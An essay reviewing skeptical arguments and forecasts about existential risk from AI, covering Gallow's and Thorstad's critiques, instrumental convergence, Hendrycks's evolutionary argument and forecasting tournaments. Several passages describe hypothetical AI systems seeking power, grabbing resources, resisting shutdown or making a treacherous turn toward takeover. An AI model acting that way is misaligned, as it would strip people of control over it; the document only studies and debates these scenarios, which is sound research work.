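In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested instrumental convergence under assumptions that seem generous to Bostrom. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Unlike the robot at the fork, Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to conquer humanity.

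When Sia has just two options, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. With three or more, an option with predictable results has an advantage. Sia evaluates an option by averaging how much she likes its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An average of several random numbers is usually middling, whereas a single random number is more often very high or very low, and the option Sia likes best will tend to be one with a very high value. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's value is proportional to

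√(p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is the probability of one outcome. This equals 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the advantage is real but small.

Gallow found two other biases, one toward preserving the agent's current desires and one toward choices that leave more choices later. He found none toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Seeking power often leaves more options but makes the future less predictable, so two of these biases conflict. In a comment on the draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular case. He concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

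The weak point in this argument is that Sia's desires are so random that knowing how much she likes one possible world tells you nothing about how much she likes an almost identical one. Real developers train AI to do things like write software and run businesses, and money and computing power help with many such jobs. That is a reason to expect more power-seeking than Gallow found, but also to look at what else the training teaches. Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, concluded in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the claim about power has an element of truth but may not predict much. Even the bias toward preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

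Gallow and Turner both modeled agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever has the best average result. People often defend this assumption with coherence arguments, like the one behind Grace's fruit example. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, a philosopher who led a reading group connected with the Global Priorities Institute, examined the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility because it will avoid exploitation, and an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting that way. He concluded that the argument fails. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written under his initials, Thornley denied that any theorem shows that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks choosing a strategy worse than another available to it.

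An agent can avoid exploitation even if no utility function fits its preferences. Suppose it prefers a painting to the same painting minus a dollar, but can't say how either compares with a vacation. No utility function fits these preferences, because the vacation would need the same score as both the painting and the painting minus a dollar. A trader could offer to swap the agent's painting for the vacation, then the vacation for the painting minus a dollar. But the agent can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than something it has already given up.

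A reader of *Will AI avoid exploitation?* suggested that it's still useful to model an AI system as a maximizer if you can't find a way to exploit it. The reader admitted that this was a little circular, since what counts as exploitation depends on how you score the results. Rejecting the coherence argument also doesn't show that AI is safe. In their reply to Grace, for example, Jenner and Treutlein assume only an AI that reliably achieves difficult objectives.

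### The evolutionary argument

Some arguments that AI systems would seek power don't depend on what most possible goals have in common. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection could favor AI systems that seek influence. He expects companies to build many systems, copy the ones that do well and abandon the others. If grabbing resources or resisting shutdown helps a system survive this competition, that behavior can spread even if it is rare at first and no developer wants it. Objections about shuffled rewards don't apply to this argument, because it relies on competition to select for power-seeking.

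A reader raised this argument in the comments on Thorstad's *Blog update* (2024). Thorstad answered that it was a different argument and would need a separate paper. He said he mostly chose arguments that had appeared in top journals and conferences, because academics tend to be skeptical of others and there is "little career value" in answering them. He doubted that the evolutionary arguments would meet that standard. The reader also suggested that all living systems seek power in the sense of minimizing "free energy", a quantity from a theory of how brains and organisms work. Thorstad replied that if almost everything seeks power in this sense, power-seeking in this sense can't be enough to show that humans will lose control.

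Thorstad's policy is a reasonable way for an academic to decide what to work on, but a poor way to decide which arguments could be right. Grace published her objections as an online essay and Garfinkel gave his in a talk, and both deserved answers. The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because customers and developers do much of the selecting, and they may prefer systems that follow instructions and are easy to turn off. Farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years, although a bull that escaped might well have more calves. Whether competition between AI companies rewards reliability or power-seeking depends on how easily buyers can tell reliable systems from power-seeking ones.

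## David Thorstad on the value of reducing existential risk

Garfinkel, Grace, and Carlsmith's reviewers mostly argued about how likely a catastrophe is. Thorstad has argued about that too, but his most original work is on how much good it does to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. He first set out this work at the Global Priorities Institute in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and developed it for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in *High risk, low reward*.

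Thorstad supposes that existential risk this century is 20%, a little above Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. He asks whether reducing it would have astronomical value, far beyond anything people could achieve by fighting poverty or disease. He accepts the ethical assumptions longtermists usually make, including that it is good to add happy people to the future. He concludes that, in most of the models he considers, high risk weakens the case for reducing it.

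### The simple model

Thorstad extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v, that each carries the same chance r of extinction, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

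At 20% risk this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

f × r × v/r = fv

The risk level, r, cancels out because when risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future saved is shorter by the same factor. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains 0.1v, and so does lowering it from 2% to 1.8%. Removing this century's risk completely gains only v, the value of one extra century.

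Comparing equal percentage-point cuts weakens the pessimist's case further. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v. Even cutting risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of v when risk starts at 20% per century. Thorstad also considered the case where each century is worth more than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting a tenth of this century's risk gains 4.5v when risk is 20% per century and about 50,000v when it is 0.2%.

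Reducing existential risk could be worth funding even if only this century's lives count. Suppose ten billion people live this century and a billion dollars could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure). The expected gain would be ten million lives at $100 each, far below GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life saved with malaria nets. Thorstad allows that some projects may be worth funding just for their benefits to people alive today. That case requires evidence of how much the money would actually reduce the risk. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of work by the research group Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy counted only the next few generations and found that reducing existential risk might not be orders of magnitude better than the best opportunities in other causes.

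### The time of perils

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This assumption is called the time of perils hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 200v instead of 0.1v.

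The gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls. The table shows the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18% in this century only, if risk otherwise stays at 20% until the dangerous period ends.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

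Thorstad compares humanity facing existential risk to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense for the person to put a lot into surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

So anyone who thinks risk is high and reducing it is astronomically valuable needs a reason to expect a short dangerous period. Thorstad examined three. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad found this too vague, and doubted that familiar trends such as better international cooperation would be enough. A united world would protect at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does, so he thought unity could make risk reduction at most twenty times as important. In the example above, risk has to fall by a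 factor of 2,000. (The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a government with twenty times the motive might cut risk by much more than that.)

Aschenbrenner, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, had offered an economic argument that Thorstad considered among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and scientists into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety, H:

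risk = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

where δ, ε and β are constants. If safety work is effective enough, risk may rise for a while but eventually falls toward zero. Thorstad replied that technology drives the risks pessimists fear most, rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Equipment that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. The model also assumes that society spends its resources optimally, although every country has a reason to leave the cost of global safety to others.

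The remaining argument was that people will be safer once they live on many planets. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord put the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad saw little reason to think that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over Earth.

### The argument in the footnote

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to end for a different reason. They think that if people manage to build aligned superintelligent AI, it will protect them from everything else. Thorstad mentioned this argument in a footnote but set it aside, saying it raised too many questions to settle in one paper. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader called this a strawman, arguing that AI was the main reason most people believed in a time of perils. Another defended Thorstad for sticking to arguments from the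 academic literature, but came to agree that this one deserved more than a footnote.

The complaint is fair when applied to Thorstad's conclusion about the time of perils. He showed that if risk is high, the astronomical value of reducing it depends on that hypothesis, which many people hadn't noticed. But he didn't show that the hypothesis is false, because he left out the argument that matters most to the people he was criticizing. His doubts about an intelligence explosion are relevant to that argument, but a fairly gradual process could also produce AI capable of removing other threats.

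In *Charting the precipice*, written for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard (2023) identified 18 premises that the AI version of the argument might need. Several come from Carlsmith and concern the danger from AI. The argument may also need humanity to survive other threats until aligned AI exists, and that AI to be able to remove those threats. The long future that follows must also be good, including for animals. Bernard didn't assign probabilities to the individual premises but thought it reasonable to give a low probability to all of them being true. Anyone who relied on this argument alone would have to be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%. Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying many moderate probabilities applies here too, and Bernard acknowledged that some of the premises may be unnecessary.

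But even a 1% chance of a time of perils greatly raises the value of reducing risk. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the one-century time of perils in the example above, and otherwise expects risk to stay at 20% forever. For them, lowering this century's risk to 18% is worth 1% of 200v plus 99% of 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times the answer from the simple model. With a 5% chance it is worth about 10v. Joe Benton made a similar calculation in a comment on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (2023), a post from Thorstad's blog. Benton assumed ten dangerous centuries, divided the result by 20 to allow for doubts about the model, and still found a very large benefit.

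This reply succeeds against the simple model, but it changes what supporters are claiming. In the 1% case, about 95% of the value comes from a future that the person thinks almost certainly won't happen. Someone who is happy to maximize expected value can accept that, but others may want better evidence before they move money away from people who are dying now. Thorstad answered that "assignments of probability are not arguments". He wanted to hear why the danger should fall if new technology is what makes the world dangerous and technology keeps advancing.

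### Three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticized some other researchers' estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. He thought they had focused on cumulative risk (the chance of a catastrophe at any point over a very long period) instead of risk per century, and had ignored background risk and population dynamics.

His main example of the focus on cumulative risk comes from Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. About 10¹⁶ people would live during that period. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one part in a hundred million would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad called this misleading rather than false, because the risk in question accumulates over ten million centuries. If each century has the same risk r, the chance of surviving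 them all is

(1 − r)^10,000,000

For this to reach even one in a hundred million, r must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% per century that many longtermists accept. An improvement that looks tiny may therefore require enormous changes, most of them in centuries that people alive today can do little to affect.

Dan Keys, another commenter on the blog post, showed how the improvement could really be small. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting a billion. Raising the 1% to 1.01% adds one in a hundred million to the chance of lasting a billion years, without changing anything about the later centuries. Ord made much the same point in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, noting that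 the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur. Bostrom needed only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk would fall that far, and Ord's own guess was much higher.

Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives takes a long future for granted. If the chance of that future is one in a million, the estimate falls to a hundred lives. Ord and Keys are right that people today don't have to make the distant future safe themselves, but as Thorstad argues, Bostrom's number still depends heavily on whether it will be safe.

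The neglect of background risk is easiest to see in a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. But people saved from a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe. Thorstad recalculated the cost of saving one year of life, and also asked what would happen if the spending reduced biological risk only in this century. These are the results for one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating biological risk:

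| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original | $18 to $50 |
| 20% total risk per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 20% total risk per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% total risk per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for good global health work was about $100. Ord replied that this was the first objection again, and that it was not unreasonable to expect humanity to last as long as a typical species. He thought it would be more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Both sides are making an assumption about later risk, and the difference between $50 and $100,000 shows why it should be stated.

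Thorstad's point about population depends less on the others. MacAskill had imagined ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years, or about 50 quadrillion lives. But demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

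This is a useful correction to the idea that humanity will grow to fill whatever space it has. But it assumes that birth rates will stay below replacement for many centuries, without policy, culture or technology ever reversing the trend. Ord thought that including the possibility of permanent decline would barely change the expected value. Even a 90% chance of decline would leave a tenth of the original total. Thorstad's figures also leave out digital minds, whose numbers might not depend on birth rates.

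### Large numbers and constant risk

The longest direct reply came from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. It first appeared as *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"* and was then posted on the EA Forum as *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise survive long enough to reach it. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100. Bentham's Bulldog argued that this reduction hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² happy people, and that a 1% chance of maximizing the population would reduce the value by only another factor of 100.

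The arithmetic is right, and Thorstad had agreed to argue in terms of expected value. But any objection will look small beside a number that big, so the reply mostly shows how much the argument depends on it. One commenter noted that the argument now needed technology able to remove nearly all other risk, and that this would make longtermism less attractive to many people, including funders. Bentham's Bulldog also appealed to the possibility of infinite value. Another commenter answered that if one action has a chance of an infinitely good outcome, so do all the alternatives, so that possibility can't help anyone choose between them.

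A better reason to reject the simple model is that constant, independent risk is a very strange assumption over long periods. At 0.01% per century, the chance of surviving a billion years is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴, and nobody knows enough about the future to be that sure of extinction. But being unsure about r doesn't make the value of reducing risk astronomical, because cutting a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv at every constant r. Astronomical value depends on the chance that later risk will be much lower than today's.

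*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives a reason to expect this in the case of AI. An asteroid could strike in any century, but superintelligence may be a danger that people face only once. If it is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, that danger is over. A benign system might also deal with the other dangers. This argument depends on the first success being decisive. If people go on building stronger systems, as Jenner and Treutlein expected, they may face the same danger repeatedly.

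Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* replaces the constant-risk assumption with 20 combinations of risk and value over time. In some, risk declines exponentially. In others, humanity passes through several "great filters", of which a single time of perils is the simplest case. The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 and vast only in some, and it depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. Rethink Priorities inferred from the finite values that a scenario with a tiny probability can't outweigh all the others, but that doesn't follow. In the example with 200v, a scenario with a 1% chance supplied nearly all the value.

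### Climate and biological risk

In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad returns to how likely catastrophe is. By the end of 2023, the series had covered climate change and biological risk, besides the posts on Carlsmith. In each case he looked up the argument behind a published estimate and asked whether it supported the number.

Thorstad began with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate risk and compared Ord's discussion with John Halstead's book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism*. Halstead put the most likely warming at around 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. The scenarios that might threaten human extinction involve 10°C to 20°C of warming and could require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth. Halstead found it hard to describe a plausible future in which people burn even all the recoverable fuel.

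Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was much higher, at 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Thorstad went through the supporting passages in *The Precipice* and found mostly familiar facts that many skeptics accept. Laboratories leak, but Ord's examples of leaks don't show that one could end civilization. The US government commissioned a thousand-page report on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the worst outcome it modeled was 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but an expert Thorstad quotes says they never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad was also unconvinced by Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, since disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a rat on Christmas Island.

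Thorstad suggested that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 wouldn't produce a single existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes objected that the next pandemic might be far deadlier, so repeating COVID-19 was the wrong test. Another reader complained that Thorstad's evidence for widespread expert skepticism came from just a few groups of researchers. Past weapons programs are also limited evidence about what better biotechnology will make possible. Thorstad made a good case that Ord hadn't justified his estimate of 1 in 30, but as with Carlsmith's report, showing that the argument for a high number is weak doesn't show that the risk is tiny.

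Thorstad's criticisms of the probabilities also don't simply add to his criticisms of the value. If total risk is much lower than Ord thought, humanity can expect a longer future, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth more, but there are fewer points to remove. In the simple model these effects cancel, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether Ord or Thorstad is right about its size.

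## Forecasters who doubted high estimates

Thorstad checked published estimates by looking up the arguments behind them, while Nuño Sempere asked how much confidence such arguments can support even when nobody has found a mistake in them. Sempere helped found Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in public competitions. In January 2023 he published an essay on why very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He objected to near-certainty, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and had recently met someone at an effective altruist social event who put the chance at 96%. His own estimate was around 10%, about the same as Ord's, and he still thought the risk was important.

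### Long arguments with loose concepts

Sempere's first worry was that a long argument can look sound and still fail because its concepts don't quite fit the world. His example was a tax on land value. The supply of land is fixed, so in theory the tax doesn't distort anyone's decisions, and this reasoning has persuaded many people. But a tax office has to value the land separately from anything the owner built on it, and doing so can reintroduce the distortions. He thought problems like this were fairly severe in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead.

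Many of the AI arguments he had absorbed seemed to be about either AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules. Deep learning systems don't look much like either. Some of the old fears, such as a drive for world domination or a treacherous turn, might still apply to them, but he couldn't tell which, so he lowered his estimate somewhat.

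He also distrusted reasoning about AI in the limit. He agreed that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous and that steady progress would eventually produce one. But this doesn't establish when the danger would arrive, and he expected weaker systems to show it first in milder forms. He also thought AI might change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which people adapted to.

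His remedy was to separate the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should hold after allowing for the argument being wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 90%, you think there is a 60% chance that its concepts hold up, and you would put the risk at 5% if they don't. (These numbers are invented.) Your overall estimate should then be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%

This is much lower than 90%, but you would need to distrust the argument far more to get down to Sempere's 10%. The result also depends on the fallback figure. Someone who would put the risk at 50% without the argument ends up at 74%, so part of the dispute is about what estimate to start with before hearing any argument.

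The most thorough reply came from a reader who thought the case for extremely high risk was very strong. The reader argued that deep learning increases the risk because it is an opaque way to build a mind and gives developers few ways to control what goes on inside. Weak early systems, in the reader's view, suggest that the danger will come later, and the delay helps only if people use it to solve alignment. This is a good answer to Sempere's point about milder early dangers. But the reader also said that reasoning about timelines was far more uncertain than reasoning about the danger itself. That is a large concession, because the estimates Sempere objected to were tied to specific dates.

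### Which arguments people hear

Sempere put a lot of weight on selection effects. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't. One of his Samotsvety colleagues compared this with religion. Full-time Christian apologists outnumber full-time opponents of Christianity, so a fair-minded newcomer to the debate will find a prepared answer to every common objection to Christianity. Similarly, someone who thinks the case for AI risk has a one-in-a-million chance of being right will usually move on to something else, though their objections might become much stronger if they spent years developing them.

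People who worry about AI could win almost every individual argument even if the evidence as a whole were against them. But they could also be right, and a colleague pointed out that biologists also have prepared answers to creationists.

The reader who defended high estimates answered that the field was old enough for people to have explored both sides, and that if worried people had already produced a thousand arguments, one more wouldn't change much. The reader added that the wider culture is biased the other way, because a machine takeover sounds like science fiction. The point about culture is fair, but the first answer probably overstated how well both sides had been explored by January 2023. Grace's list of objections was five months old, and most of the philosophical papers on power-seeking hadn't come out yet.

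However, knowing that the arguments are a biased sample doesn't tell you how far to lower your estimate. An 80,000 Hours employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said they had already lowered theirs because of concerns like Sempere's. They found the arguments of highly worried experts persuasive, but ended up near 5% after the adjustment. Another reader asked why they had stopped at 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000, and suspected that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out. Sempere's essay doesn't answer that question, which also applies to his own estimate of 10%.

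The essay's third complaint was about the community's reasoning. Sempere had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he thought that taking people away from their normal lives makes them receptive to new ideas whether or not the ideas are true. He had been involved in a rationality camp for young people, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organized until 2019. He quoted a CFAR cofounder who had left and who said the organization's workshops partly aimed to make people scared of AI risk. A reader who had attended two of them said neither had seemed dishonest. Sempere treated the camp as a reason to change his own mind and didn't necessarily expect it to apply elsewhere. The Bay Area pattern is ambiguous in any case, because people who move there also meet many of the researchers who build AI. (He mentioned social pressure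 to accept Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method, too.)

### Samotsvety's estimates

Sempere was more skeptical than most of his group, Samotsvety. Four months before his essay, Samotsvety (2022) surveyed eleven of its forecasters, dropped the highest and lowest answers, and averaged the rest as odds.

| Question | All 11 forecasters | The 5 less involved in effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
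| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The five in the middle column were not highly engaged effective altruists before they joined the group. They were slightly more confident than the group as a whole that AGI would arrive this century, and much less confident that it would end badly. Five people are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Sempere's worry about selection. It would also fit if people who find the risk plausible tend to join effective altruism.

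Almost everyone in the group gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The member who compiled the survey had expected "tons of skepticism" when the group discussed Carlsmith's report. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed the report, and they had gone through it section by section over several weekly meetings. Their estimates were therefore better informed than those from a quick survey, but the report they had studied was a long argument for taking the risk seriously.

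Samotsvety (2024) later gave estimates for the next ten years, with comments from the forecasters. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within the decade at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. Those figures imply about a 40% chance overall, but this forecaster was including deaths in wars fought with AI. Another wrote that their estimate oscillated between 0.2% and 20%.

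### A bet that pays only if people survive

Vasco Grilo's estimates were far lower than Sempere's. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) guessed that the annual chance of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to doubt the value of reducing existential risk and now preferred animal welfare.

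It's hard to bet on extinction in the usual way because a winner who predicted it can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this in a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. As Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime but must return it with extra if the world doesn't end. Caplan has since made a second bet on these terms with Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030.

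Grilo made a much bigger bet, transferring €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo planned to direct the money to The Humane League, an animal charity.

The bet is effectively a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. Like any loan, it wouldn't have to be repaid if everyone died, so one commenter argued that Colbourn should have borrowed the money more cheaply, however likely he thought doom was. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income and that loans against his cryptocurrency might become expensive. He mainly wanted to fund PauseAI immediately and show that he was serious. Another commenter objected that bets made for publicity are weaker evidence of what people believe.

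Collecting is also a problem, because a person who expects the world to end has little reason to keep savings for afterward. Some readers wanted Colbourn to put up his house as security, but he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo mostly relied on what he knew about Colbourn.

Grilo calculated that the bet would beat investing in stocks if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment. Anyone who trusted Colbourn to pay should therefore have accepted the same terms if they put the chance of doom by the end of 2027 below about 40%. Several commenters who were worried about AI offered to bet against Colbourn. The bet is a fair test of Colbourn's view but not of Grilo's, because both Grilo and someone who gave doom a 5% chance would expect people to still be alive in 2028.

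Grilo's estimate of one in ten million needs separate support. He had compared such risks with the rate at which wild mammals go extinct, about one in a million a year. That comparison is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes, but it is of very little use for estimating the risk from AI, because other mammals have not tried to build something more intelligent than themselves.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

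The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which, unlike Grilo and Colbourn, participants were paid to try to persuade each other. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked in teams, explained their forecasts and tried to improve one another's. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds.

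Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast. For questions beyond 2030, the institute instead used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores, and participants could also win prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these medians:

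| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The superforecasters' 0.0001% is roughly one in ten million a year, so their short-run estimate of the risk from AI was about as low as Grilo's figure. However, his figure covered extinction from every cause, and theirs for every cause was about a hundred times higher. Their AI estimate for 2100 was also 3,800 times their estimate for 2030, so projecting the early figure forward would be a mistake.

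These questions leave out a permanent AI takeover in which few people die, which Ord and Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe, so the 0.38% is not directly comparable with Ord's 10% or Samotsvety's 25%. Superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's broader question gave an estimate of 1% for a period thirty years shorter.

Many of the skeptical arguments in the tournament were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, others would fight back, and an AI would have little reason to spend resources finding the last survivors. These are decent reasons to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but much weaker reasons to doubt that humans could lose control of it.

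Part of the gap between the groups was about when AGI would come. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI existed by 2070:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

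The first row includes only people who answered the survey. The experts' figure is nearly nine times the superforecasters' in that row and a little over twice as high in the last. So most of the superforecasters' optimism about this century came from expecting the worst outcomes to take longer. Despite their low estimates, they still thought AI deserved attention. When the institute asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the major risks, AI got the largest share.

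### Why nobody moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were impartially sifting evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when a question won't resolve for decades. Strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were, which supports the second explanation. This evidence counts mainly against the worried side, although the skeptics held their views just as firmly.

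Some participants blamed the format. They communicated mostly in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another had wanted to discuss the disagreements in more depth on calls. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Both groups were also unusual, which makes the gap between them hard to interpret. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% estimate isn't representative of AI researchers in general. The people who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasting. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) weighted forecasters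 by their performance on resolved questions, usually hundreds of them, and estimated a 3.4% chance of near-extinction from AI by 2100, much closer to the experts' figure.

The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answers. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to the topic or to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter, because the dispute is between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

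### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with far fewer people. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Participants read background material, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

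At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the skeptics' median had risen only to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen to 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had told them.

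The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Both also expected AI to become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

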